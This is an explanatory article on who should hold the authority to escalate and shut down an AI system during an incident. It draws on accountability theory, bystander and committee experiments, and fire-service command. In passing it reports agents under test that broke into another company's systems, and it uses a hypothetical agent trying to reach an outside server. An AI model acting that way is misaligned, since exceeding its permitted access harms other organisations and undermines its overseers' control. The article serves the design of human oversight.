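# Named individuals or committees: who should decide to escalate and shut down in an AI incident

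## What it means to own a shutdown decision

Ownership of a shutdown decision covers who, in an organisation that builds or runs an AI system, may stop the system when it misbehaves, and who must answer for that choice afterwards. A shutdown can stop the whole system or one of its runs, temporarily or permanently. It normally follows escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with more authority to act on it. Fire services, oil companies and banks had to decide who should hold this kind of authority long before AI developers did. Some organisations give the decision to a named individual, while others leave it with a team, a rota or a committee.

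Who should decide to shut down an AI system became a pressing question in 2026. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, now work for hours or days inside company networks. That summer, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had failed to act on warning signs weeks earlier. US lawmakers want "kill switches" for such cases, but Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still unclear who would use them and when that would be justified.

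The same uncertainty arises inside a company. Suppose that at two in the morning a monitoring program flags an agent that is trying to reach a server outside its test environment. The alert goes to three teams, each with one person awake. The security engineer can see that the traffic looks wrong, but she doesn't know whether the researchers expected it. The researcher on duty understands the experiment, but it belongs to a colleague, and stopping it would throw away a week of computing. The infrastructure engineer could end the run with one command, but nobody has told him whether he may. Each has a decent reason to wait for the others, and the bystander effect, the finding that a person is less likely to help when others are present, gives a further reason to expect delay.

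### Responsibility, authority and accountability

Everyday talk of "owning" a decision mixes up responsibility, authority and accountability. Responsibility is the duty to do a task, such as watching the alerts. Authority is the right to make a decision without asking anyone else. Accountability is having to answer afterwards for what one did or failed to do.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability concerns past conduct, so it differs from control, which includes orders given in advance. It can still shape behaviour beforehand, because people who expect hard questions adjust what they do.

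A person can have responsibility, authority or accountability without the other two. In the hypothetical incident, the security engineer has responsibility without authority: her job is to read alerts, but she cannot stop a research run. The head of research can stop any run, but he has no duty to watch them and he is asleep. The head of safety, who hears about the incident the next morning, may have to explain it to the board, though she could not have prevented it. If the board then blames her for the whole organisation's failure, it is scapegoating her.

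The infrastructure engineer's case shows that the ability to stop a system is also a separate matter. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a stopping mechanism, who may not be the technology's developer or owner. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system, and institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. A company can have technical control without institutional control, as the invented company does at two in the morning.

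Writing a name into a policy therefore achieves little by itself. The person named needs a working means of stopping the system and the right to use it without being asked. It is unfair to make them answer for the result unless they have both. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' terms, a record of who decided what provides answerability, which becomes accountability only if it can lead to correction, reform or a sanction.

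### Four ways to assign the decision

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored AI developers' safety policies, found that risk ownership was poorly defined across the field and that only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners.

The simplest arrangement is a named decider with a deputy who takes over when that person is away, so that one identified person holds the decision at any given moment. Everyone who sees an alert knows whom to call, and the person they call knows that nobody else will act. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person, rather than a committee, function or job title, to own every consequential AI decision, so that ownership isn't lost in a group. They say expressly that one person should not bear responsibility for the failure of a whole institution, but organisations may not respect that limit after a disaster. If a lone decider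 is absent or makes a mistake, the whole arrangement stops working.

Under committee ownership, a group holds the decision jointly and no member answers for it alone. For example, the Abu Dhabi company G42 has a governance board that brings together its top lawyer, the person who runs technology risk and two executives who work on responsible AI. Such a group knows more than any one member and may catch a mistake that a tired person would make alone, but it has to meet before it can decide. A great deal also depends on the voting rule, which policies tend to treat as a detail. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch, so the group can stop almost immediately. If every committee member must agree to stop, one absent or hesitant member is enough to keep the system running.

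An on-call team is made up of the people on duty to answer alerts at a given hour. They are awake and close to the evidence, which a senior executive or board may not be. Some responders are allowed to end any run immediately, while others can only wake a manager. If an alert goes to the whole team and no one is in the lead, the team has to decide as a small committee without a chair.

The fourth arrangement is a default-stop rule, under which the system stops unless someone shows in time that it is safe to continue. Stock exchanges do something similar when they halt trading at a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make the choice in a panic. As Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, human judgement is still needed to define, measure and verify the trigger. It therefore matters who sets the threshold and who may override it.

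In practice, organisations mix these forms. OpenAI now pages staff around the clock for the most severe alerts, and expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This combines an on-call arrangement with a default-stop rule. The duty falls on teams, and the deadline partly substitutes for naming a responsible person.

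### The problem of many hands

It takes deliberate design to get one person to answer for a decision. In the classic explanation, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for what a modern state does, because many officials contribute to it in many ways. He called this the problem of many hands. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everyone together, and he thought that both distort the idea of responsibility.

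Thompson's own proposal, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), is that a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. This test rules out the common excuse that someone else would have done the same thing anyway. If that excuse cleared one person, it would clear each of the others too, and nobody would be responsible. Each of the three people reading the alert could offer a version of it by saying that either of the others could have stopped the run.

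Even a thorough search for individual fault may not explain the scale of the harm, however, because the separate errors behind an oil spill or a banking crisis, added together, still look small beside the damage. The search can also be too awkward to attempt. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and deliberately assigned no individual blame; one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks the omission made the report less useful to later decision makers. He proposes that organisations designate overseers before the next failure, with the independence and knowledge to do the job, so that everyone will know whom to blame if they neglect it. He concedes the irony that this means creating more hands, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities."

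The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the argument to computing in the 1990s. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-authored, summarises the four levels at which she saw the problem. No one person at a company is responsible for all the decisions made in developing its software. Different groups of engineers write different modules. Programs depend on other programs, which may be unreliable. Hardware failures can be hard to tell apart from faults in the code.

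Machine learning involves still more people. Different groups frame the task and gather the data, choose the type of model, train many versions and pick the best by some measure, and monitor the model in use. Often they start from a model that another company trained, itself built by many people. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through all these groups as a technical challenge that people can meet, but it is slow work, and there is no time for it during an incident.

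When it is hard to tell who is responsible, Bovens says an outside forum can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any one member on behalf of all, or each person in proportion to their contribution. He considers the last the fairest, but it also needs the most information about who did what.

A shutdown decision is about what happens next, so an organisation can assign it without settling who caused the incident. A hundred people may have contributed to an agent's behaviour, in proportions that no inquiry will ever settle, but the organisation can name in a policy who may stop the agent and list their phone number. This is the best argument for naming someone. The danger is that the named person is then the easiest of the hundred to single out. An inquiry that stops at their failure to shut the agent down leaves out everyone who built it and the managers who chose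 how much monitoring to pay for.

### Where the minutes go

The time to stop runs from the first sign of trouble until the system has stopped, and it has five parts. Detection lasts until a monitor or a person registers the sign. Recognition lasts until somebody understands that it means trouble. Escalation lasts until the warning reaches a person with authority to act, decision until that person chooses what to do, and execution until the system has stopped.

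Naming a decider mainly speeds up escalation and decision, because nobody has to search for someone who may act or wait for a group to agree. It helps much less with the other parts of a response, which can take the longest. One of these is recognition, since a decider cannot act on a warning that nobody has understood. The radiation machine Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts that one of the machine's operators had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. At OpenAI, about two months passed between engineers first seeing odd traffic and the audit that made clear what it meant.

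A shutdown decision can also fail in execution. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut power to a runaway AI system fast enough, and that backup generators might keep it running anyway. They criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

In a hypothetical example, the same incident happens under two arrangements, with the same monitoring and the same off switch in both.

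| Part of the time to stop | Shared ownership (minutes) | Named decider (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 10 |
| Recognition | 20 | 20 |
| Escalation | 90 | 15 |
| Decision | 60 | 10 |
| Execution | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 195 | 70 |

Naming a decider saves 125 minutes, all in two rows of the table. But the decider will sometimes be asleep, on a flight or without a phone. If the decider is unreachable one time in ten, and each such time adds 240 minutes while others work out who may act instead, the average becomes 70 + 0.1 × 240 = 94 minutes, still less than half the 195 minutes under shared ownership. On these numbers, shared ownership would be quicker on average only if the decider were unreachable more than half the time.

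The arrangement is faster on average, but in the slowest tenth of cases the system runs for 310 minutes, nearly two hours longer than under shared ownership. This hardly matters if the damage is roughly the same each minute. But if an agent is spreading from one machine to the next, the one slow case may do more harm than the nine quick ones prevent.

If a deputy is as reliable as the decider and their absences are independent, both will be out of reach only one time in a hundred. The average then drops back to 72.4 minutes, recovering 21.6 of the 24 minutes lost. But their absences can easily coincide, for example if both are at the same conference or rely on the same phone network when it fails. Alternatively, a default-stop rule can make the system halt by itself when the decider is unreachable. If this reduces the added delay from 240 minutes to 30, the average is 73 minutes even without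 a deputy, though some of those halts will be unnecessary.

### What would count as evidence

The invented figures show where naming a person could help. Finding out whether it does, and by how much, will take experiments and the records of real organisations. Three results would support the case for naming people.

The most direct measure is a shorter time to stop the system, with each part of that time measured separately where the records allow. If the total falls because a company bought better monitors, the improvement came from detection. The next measure would be fewer ignored warnings, meaning warnings that reached someone but led to neither action nor a written reason for inaction. This covers incidents in which nobody ever stops the system, which the first measure misses because they have no stopping time to record.

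Finally, these gains should come without more wrong stops or concealed errors. A person who is solely accountable for a disaster has a motive to stop everything at the first sign of trouble, while being solely accountable for a costly halt gives them a motive to ignore warnings. Either may be tempted to alter the record. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome, by asking whether the decider disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. They warn that judging by outcomes alone encourages surgeons to keep their death rates down by refusing high-risk patients.

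The same reasoning makes a count of stops a poor measure. A high count may reflect alert supervision or careless work upstream that keeps producing emergencies. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. Concealment is harder to count because a successful cover-up leaves no record. The closest thing to a test is to compare the errors staff report themselves with those an outside audit finds, before and after someone is named as the decision's owner.

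## Experiments on bystanders, assigned helpers and committees

Psychologists have timed how long people take to raise an alarm since the 1960s, when a murder in New York prompted the first experiments. In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in a residential street. The *New York Times* reported that at least 38 neighbours had watched from their apartments and that none had phoned the police. Later researchers have questioned this account, but at the time preachers and professors took it as a sign of moral decay.

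Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, thought the neighbours' situation explained their inaction better than their character did. Each neighbour could see lights and figures in the other windows and knew that others were watching, but could not tell what they were doing. In that position, no one feels that the duty to act is theirs in particular or expects much of the blame for doing nothing, and it is easy to tell oneself that "somebody else must be doing something". Psychologists call this weakening of each person's sense of duty when several people share it diffusion of responsibility.

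### The seizure experiment

To test the idea, Darley and Latané recruited 72 psychology students at New York University, 59 of them women, for what the students thought was a discussion of personal problems at college. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, and the system let only one person speak at a time. The other voices were recordings. One of them, a man who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, began to stammer, begged for help, said he was going to die, choked and went quiet. The researchers measured how long each student took to leave the room and tell the assistant at the end of the corridor, up to a limit of six minutes.

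The experiment mainly compared students who believed they alone could hear the seizure with students who believed one or four others could hear it too.

| Others believed to be listening | Students | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to report | Calculated chance that at least one listener reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 1 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
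| 4 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from Darley and Latané's paper. If each of n listeners acts with probability p, without knowing what the others do, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes in, help was as likely to be on the way with five listeners as with one. But sharing the duty delayed help during the first minute. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, while none of the students who believed that four others were listening had done so.

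Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still torn about what to do and had never decided against helping. Students in the larger groups said afterwards that knowing others were listening had made no difference to them, but they had been slower to help than students in smaller groups. A company therefore learns little by asking its staff whether they would act on an alert that also went to two other teams.

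Darley and Latané's students could not see one another. When people share a room, they also look to each other for clues, and if everyone seems calm, each may conclude that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Schwartz and Gottlieb, in *Bystander reactions to a violent theft*, separated pluralistic ignorance from diffusion of responsibility by exposing 72 male Israeli students to a staged crime. They varied whether a student knew that the other bystanders had not reacted, and whether those bystanders would know what he did. Some students were the only bystander, so the researchers could isolate the effect of other people's presence. They found that diffusion of responsibility reduced helping.

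Pluralistic ignorance delays recognition of an incident, while diffusion of responsibility delays escalation and the decision to shut down. Naming a decider addresses only diffusion of responsibility, because an engineer who takes a quiet chat channel as proof that odd traffic is expected won't call the decider.

### When other people make help more likely

The bystander effect holds on average, but it varies a great deal with the situation. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 separate results from research between the 1960s and 2010, covering more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The effect was smaller when the situation was dangerous, when an attacker was present and when the risk of helping was physical. It was also smaller when the other bystanders were not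 strangers, and when they were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing. In some dangerous emergencies the effect disappeared or reversed.

Fischer had already run an experiment of this kind, which the British Psychological Society described. Participants saw a man become violent and could go to help the woman with him. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those with another person beside them. The other person's presence made little difference when the man was large and brutish and the danger was obvious, with 44% helping when alone and 40% when accompanied.

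Fischer and colleagues suggested that the pattern arises because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and because other bystanders can provide physical support against an attacker. Neither reason carries over easily to an AI incident. A line in a log showing an agent trying to reach an outside server does not look dangerous, and stopping a run does not take physical strength. The alert at two in the morning is closer to the case of the skinny man, where the bystander effect was strongest, although colleagues who know each other should hesitate less than strangers.

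*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, goes further against the popular story that bystanders don't help. The study examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from mild arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for example by making calming gestures, standing between the people fighting, pulling an aggressor away or consoling a victim. The study found no significant difference between the three countries, though people feel much less safe in public in South Africa.

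More bystanders also made it more likely that someone would step in, with each extra person multiplying the odds by about 1.1. Ten more bystanders would raise the odds from ten to one, roughly the study's average, to about 26 to one, an increase in probability from 91% to 96%.

These results are compatible with Darley and Latané's. On average 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so about three in four did nothing. The victim still got help because so many people were there. As Philpot and colleagues point out, researchers had spent decades studying individual bystanders' choices and had mostly neglected whether anyone at all would help, which is what matters to a victim.

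However, the bystanders in the street footage could see one another and join in once someone had moved first, whereas the three people reading the hypothetical alert sit at separate screens, much like the students in their separate rooms. Philpot and colleagues also recorded whether anyone intervened but not how long it took, so their result doesn't measure delay.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Game theory produces a similar pattern without assuming confusion or weakness of character. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed a game for N people. If at least one person acts, everyone receives a benefit b. Whoever acts loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. The players choose at the same time and cannot talk. Each would act if they knew that nobody else would, but would prefer that somebody else did it.

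Suppose every player holds back with the same probability q. A player who acts receives b − c for certain. A player who holds back receives b unless all N − 1 others hold back too, so that choice is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. In equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their own choice, the two must be worth the same. If one were worth more, everyone would choose it. Setting them equal gives q^(N−1) = c/b, and the chance that nobody acts is

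q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If acting costs a quarter of the benefit, so that c/b is 0.25, the results are these:

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 20 | 7% | 23% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 25% |

Here, larger groups are less reliable, even though every member wants the problem solved. A person who knows they are alone always acts, because b is greater than c.

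That certainty depends on the model's assumptions and is stronger than the evidence supports. In the seizure experiment, 15% of lone listeners had not reported the emergency by the time the voice cut out, although all of them did eventually. The model also leaves out delay, since everyone chooses once and at the same time, and it assumes that every player already recognises the emergency, which real responders often do not.

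The most important assumption is that everyone behaves alike. The game has other equilibria in which one particular player always acts and the rest never do. No one has a reason to deviate, because the person who acts knows that nobody else will, and the others know that somebody will. Without communication, the players have difficulty agreeing on who should act. Naming someone in a policy settles that, and can work without any threat of punishment as long as everyone has read the policy.

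A decider who misses one call in ten, as in the earlier example, is more reliable than five volunteers, who fail 18% of the time, but less reliable than two, who fail 6% of the time. In the model, adding a deputy who gets the same alert at the same moment with the same duty turns a sole owner into one of two volunteers and raises the chance of failure from zero to 6%. A deputy whose duty begins only after the decider has failed to answer for, say, five minutes avoids this problem, because both always know whose turn it is.

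Finally, the person who acts has to gain more than they lose. An engineer who stops a run for a false alarm may lose standing with colleagues, while the benefit of preventing a break-in goes mostly to the company and to strangers. If c is larger than b for the individual, nobody acts in the model, whether the duty falls on a group or on one named person. An employer can change this by not punishing reasonable false alarms and by making people answer for unexplained inaction.

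### Asking one person

Several experiments test whether people are more likely to act when someone has asked them to. *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (Moriarty, 1975) describes thefts staged at Jones Beach, New York, in the summer of 1972. One team member put down a blanket and a portable radio beside a stranger and walked away, and a second then took the radio. Posner (2020) reports that four of 20 strangers intervened when nobody had asked them to, and 19 of 20 did when the owner had first asked them to watch the belongings. Moriarty found the same pattern with a suitcase in New York's self-service cafeterias.

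People who had agreed to watch the radio were more likely to notice the theft, so part of the gain came before anyone had to decide whether to act. The hypothetical timings earlier in this reference gave the named decider no advantage in detection or recognition. Moriarty's result suggests that this was too cautious, at least for a decider who is also watching, since people may read alerts differently when they know they are responsible for them.

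The beach was a favourable setting, though, because the victim made the request face to face, the duty lasted a few minutes, and the stranger had said yes. *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft* (Austin, 1979) found in a pretest that bystanders did not intervene at all without a prior verbal commitment, although in the main studies severe harm to the victim led to a high rate of intervention. A manager who names someone in a policy document without asking them assigns the duty without obtaining that commitment.

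A role can have a similar effect even when it has nothing to do with emergencies. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988) made students leaders or subordinates in a group task and then staged a choking fit. Leaders were quite likely to help, even though this broke the experimenter's instructions and ended their leadership role. Most subordinates did not help. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that being in charge of one thing makes people feel responsible more generally.

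If a named decider feels more responsible, the people around that decider may feel less so, and they are usually the first to see signs of trouble. In *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters*, Diener, Beaman and colleagues (1976) observed more than 1,300 children who had a chance to steal sweets and money. In some groups an adult made one child responsible for the group, and this increased stealing among children who had not given their names. Trick-or-treating children are very different from engineers, but people in any setting could plausibly feel freer to do as they like once somebody else will answer for the result. This is a reason to keep a duty to escalate on everyone who sees an alert, and to give one person only the decision to shut down.

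### Sending it to everybody

Email experiments more closely resemble how people receive alerts. Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam, at the Technion in Israel, posed as a female student and emailed 240 people there to ask whether the institute had a biology faculty. Some were the only recipient, while others saw four more listed. According to Hashout (2007), 64% of sole recipients replied, compared with about half of those in a group, and sole recipients were twice as likely to give a very helpful answer.

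Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, ran a larger test with a slightly more demanding request. They sent 400 graduate students an email that appeared to come from a fellow student who could not find the library's web address. Each student was shown as the only recipient or as one of two, 15 or 50. Of those who saw no other name or just one, 36% replied, compared with 14% of those who saw 14 or 49 other names. Reply rates were almost the same for one recipient as for two, and for 15 as for 50, so they did not fall in proportion to group size. The volunteer's dilemma, however, predicts a clear fall from one person to two.

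The bystander effect did not appear in every study of this kind. Blair and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students were asked to fill in an online survey, and the number of other recipients made no difference. They suggest that people assume a survey needs many answers, so they don't think someone else's reply makes theirs unnecessary. Responsibility seems to diffuse only when one person can do the task for everybody, which is usually true of stopping a system.

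Writing to more people can still raise the sender's chance of getting a reply. If five recipients each reply independently with a probability of one half, the chance of at least one reply is 97%, compared with 64% from a single recipient. With Blair and colleagues' figures, 15 real recipients at 14% each would give a 90% chance of an answer, against 36% from one. This is a serious argument for paging the whole team, and those who favour named individuals need to answer it.

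The argument holds as long as one reply is enough and replying takes almost no effort. Stopping a run is a bigger step than typing a web address. Each additional person woken at two in the morning also loses sleep, and staff who see many alerts that others handle may learn to ignore all of them. At the trading firm Knight Capital, a group of employees received automated warning emails in 2012 and nobody acted on them. The email experiments didn't measure response speed, because Blair and colleagues could not reliably record when people opened the messages.

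An alert can go to many people and still name one of them. Blair and colleagues describe a study in which a researcher entered 400 chat rooms and asked how to look up a user's profile. Help took longer to arrive in rooms with more people when he asked the whole room, but this link nearly disappeared when he addressed one person by name. The study was correlational, so something else about the busier rooms may have slowed the replies.

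### A name added to a team

The best workplace evidence comes from Meta, where another engineer has to review each code change before it goes live. The author can ask a particular colleague or a whole team, but each team member may think that someone else will probably do the review. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 12,500 authors to two equal groups. In one group, whenever an author asked only a team, software kept the team on the request and also assigned one named reviewer, picked at random from the three people it rated most suitable.

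Time in review fell by 11.6%, counting the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer or under active review but not the time its author spends reworking it. Reviewers spent as long looking at each change as before, so they did not seem to be rushing. One engineer worried that the newly assigned people would neglect their other reviews, but the researchers found no slowdown in changes that already had a named reviewer. Meta then adopted the rule for every change sent only to a team.

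The software chose people who knew the code, so better matching could explain the gain, and the name might have mattered less. Two other experiments in the same paper weaken that explanation. On 82,000 code changes, a better recommendation system raised the share of reviews in which one of its top three suggestions took part from 59% to 73%, but the time in review did not change significantly. An experiment on 28,000 authors that steered reviews towards less busy colleagues did not change it either. Only the experiment that named a reviewer where none had been named before made reviews faster, though the comparison is imperfect because authors could ignore the suggestions in the other two.

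The hypothetical incident earlier assumed that a named decider would cut the time to stop by nearly two thirds, but the reduction at Meta was a little over a tenth. Code review is routine work, with no alarm and no immediate damage from waiting, and a reviewer who opens a change still has to read it. Rigby and colleagues did not measure whether the named reviewers caught more or fewer faults. They checked for careless reviewing by measuring the time people spent on the page, which would miss a reviewer who looked for just as long and approved a bad change.

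### The case for groups

None of these experiments tested a committee. In *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan tested the usual criticism that committees are slow. Princeton students acted as central bankers, alone and in groups of five, and set interest rates in a simulated economy. The economy changed at a moment the students did not know in advance, and they had to detect the change from noisy data and respond. They lost points for moving too early on a false signal or for moving too late. A second task, with the same structure, asked them to notice when the mix of coloured balls in an urn had shifted.

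Groups scored better than individuals in both tasks and did not wait for more data before acting. Groups that had to be unanimous were no slower than groups that decided by majority. In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan repeated the monetary experiment with Berkeley students in groups of four and eight, some with a designated leader. The groups beat individuals again, and those with a leader did no better than those without.

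This experiment is the strongest experimental evidence against naming a decider. Its task resembles a shutdown decision in some important respects, because the signal is ambiguous and there is a penalty for a wrong move as well as for a late one. The bystander experiments have no penalty for a wrong move. The result also casts doubt on whether giving a committee a chair is enough to get the benefits of individual ownership.

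But Blinder and Morgan measured delay in rounds of data, not minutes. A group that acts after seeing the same number of quarterly figures as an individual may have spent much longer discussing each one, and during an incident the data keep arriving while the group talks. The experiments also leave out escalation, because the groups were already sitting together with the question in front of them. The unanimity result calls for the same caution because all five members were present, had the same information and shared the same goal, whereas a research head and a security head may want different things.

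Groups do not always catch a member's mistake. Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues (2010), in *Human factors in resuscitation*, review simulator studies in which doctors and nurses treat a life-sized manikin whose vital signs an operator controls. In one study, 20 teams of three hospital physicians faced a patient with a severe allergic reaction whose complaints misleadingly suggested a collapsed lung. Only six teams made the right diagnosis without help, compared with 17 of 20 when the researchers removed the misleading complaints. In half of the teams, at least one doctor reported hearing uneven breath sounds, or none on one side, though the manikin's breathing was the same on both sides. No colleague corrected any of them, even when several had listened to the patient. Teams did better when members reasoned aloud and connected pieces of information.

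### Leadership in an emergency

In a randomised trial of leadership under time pressure, Hunziker and colleagues put 237 medical students, in teams of three, through a simulated cardiac arrest and then gave each team one of two short lessons. One covered technique, such as the position of the arms and shoulders. The other took ten minutes and told students to decide what to do, assign tasks, speak in short, clear statements and make sure the team followed the standard procedure. Four months later the teams returned for another simulated arrest.

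The teams with the leadership lesson began resuscitation after a median of 44 seconds, against 67 seconds for the others. They kept it going without interruption for 120 of the first 180 seconds, against 87 for the others. Correct arm and shoulder positions were more common in the teams with the technical lesson, at 59% against 23%. Every minute of delay in resuscitation can reduce a patient's chance of survival by up to 10%, so starting 23 seconds sooner matters.

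However, the trial taught everyone in the team how to lead and left them to decide who would. It therefore supports clear direction and explicit tasks, which a team might achieve without a policy that names a leader. *The impact of written leadership instructions* (2020) is closer to a test of appointing a leader. The researchers chose a leader at random in each of 20 teams of six medical students, and gave every member brief written advice on leading and following. These teams kept up resuscitation for 65% of the first five minutes, compared with 52% in 16 teams that had not received the advice. Because the teams received a leader and the advice together, and the comparison teams came from an earlier study, nobody can tell how much the appointment contributed.

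Blinder and Morgan found no benefit from having a leader, while the resuscitation studies found that leadership helped considerably. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Setting an interest rate is a single judgement, which several people can improve by pooling their views. A resuscitation needs several people to do different things at once, so someone has to divide up the work. A shutdown involves both kinds of task. Deciding whether an agent's behaviour is dangerous benefits from more than one view, while revoking credentials, isolating machines and warning other companies benefits from direction. A sensible arrangement could be for one person to hear the others' objections and then decide, without having to wait for them to agree.

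### From students to trained responders

Most bystanders in these experiments were students or strangers who owed the victim nothing. On-call staff have accepted a duty, are paid for it, know their colleagues and have often practised, all of which should weaken the bystander effect. They have already made the sort of promise that Moriarty's beachgoers made, so naming one person should make less difference to them than it did to the beachgoers. Meta's engineers are the nearest comparison in these studies, since reviewing code was already part of their job. The effect of about a tenth found there may be a better guide than the rise from four in 20 to 19 in 20 among the beachgoers.

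Training does not remove the problem, though. Hunziker and colleagues describe 16 teams of three healthcare workers in a simulated cardiac arrest, all of whom knew what to do in theory. Only six teams met the performance standard, and they showed more leadership and assigned tasks more explicitly than the others. Earlier studies found that nurses with adequate technical training still hesitated to use a defibrillator when no physician was there. The infrastructure engineer in the hypothetical incident is in much the same position as those nurses.

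Even experienced people lose time if they have to form a team during an emergency. Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues (2009), in *Hands-on time during cardiopulmonary resuscitation is affected by the process of teambuilding*, randomly assigned general practitioners and hospital doctors either to teams that were complete when the cardiac arrest began or to teams that assembled on the spot. The improvised teams gave less uninterrupted resuscitation in the first three minutes, gave the first electric shock later and had more trouble establishing who was leading. An AI incident that involves security, research and infrastructure will usually bring together people who have not worked as a team before.

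Simulators have limits, because staff know that a camera is recording them and skill with a manikin does not always transfer to patients. However, some evidence from real emergencies agrees with the simulations. In recordings of 20 resuscitation attempts, clearer leadership was associated with better teamwork and better performance. Leaders who did hands-on work tended to lead less effectively, and their teams did worse as a result. The person deciding whether to escalate or shut down an AI system may well have the same difficulty if they are also searching the logs for the cause of an alert.

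A larger limitation of the bystander experiments is that acting was always right. Participants faced an apparent seizure, the theft of a radio or a request for a library's address. None had to weigh the harm of a false stop against the harm of a delay, or answer to a manager for the decision. Even so, the students in the seizure experiment worried about making fools of themselves, and 20 of the 65 who filled in a checklist afterwards had suspected that the seizure was fake. For responders who see dozens of false alerts a week, that kind of suspicion will usually be correct, and it may delay them more than the presence of colleagues does.

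The resuscitation studies also show how leadership can lapse when it passes from one person to another. In the 20 teams of intensive care nurses that Hunziker and colleagues studied, a junior doctor joined after the arrest had begun. Every nurse gave up the lead as soon as the doctor came in, but some doctors did not take it. Teams performed better when the doctor led within the first 30 seconds, and leading later made no such difference. The senior physicians, who arrived last, helped most by asking good questions and leaving the junior doctor in charge.

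## The Incident Command System and the Grenfell Tower fire

The Incident Command System is a formal method that fire services use to decide who leads an emergency and how the lead passes from one person to the next. It began in California in the 1970s as a way to manage wildfires. As Seibel (2016) recounts in *Missing the mark*, the Phoenix Fire Department later adapted it for smaller fires. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US government adopted it for every kind of emergency so that fire, police and medical services would work under the same arrangement.

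### How command works

The first responder to arrive takes command, however junior, and keeps it until somebody formally takes over. This prevents the hesitation seen in groups of bystanders, because no one has to volunteer or wait for the others. In the hypothetical AI incident, whichever of the three engineers opened the alert first would be in command and could ask the other two for help.

The commander does every job not yet assigned to someone else, and hands out jobs such as running operations or planning ahead as more people arrive. Each person reports to only one supervisor, a principle called unity of command, so that nobody receives conflicting orders. A supervisor should direct between three and seven people, ideally five. If there would be more than seven, the commander adds a layer of supervisors. With five subordinates who each supervise five others, a commander can direct 30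 people without anyone supervising more than five.

Command can change hands several times during a long emergency. The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one on everything needed to carry on safely, and the other responders learn who is now in charge. Command should go to whoever is best qualified for that emergency, not automatically to the highest-ranking officer, so a senior officer may arrive and leave a capable junior in command. The weakness of this rule is that a senior officer who ought to take over may not do so.

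The Incident Command System has a form of committee, called unified command, for emergencies that involve several agencies. A chemical spill, for example, may concern the fire service, the police and an environmental regulator, none of which can give orders to the others. As FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, teaches it, the agencies' commanders agree on common objectives and make decisions jointly, but each employee still reports to one supervisor, so the people doing the work receive one set of orders.

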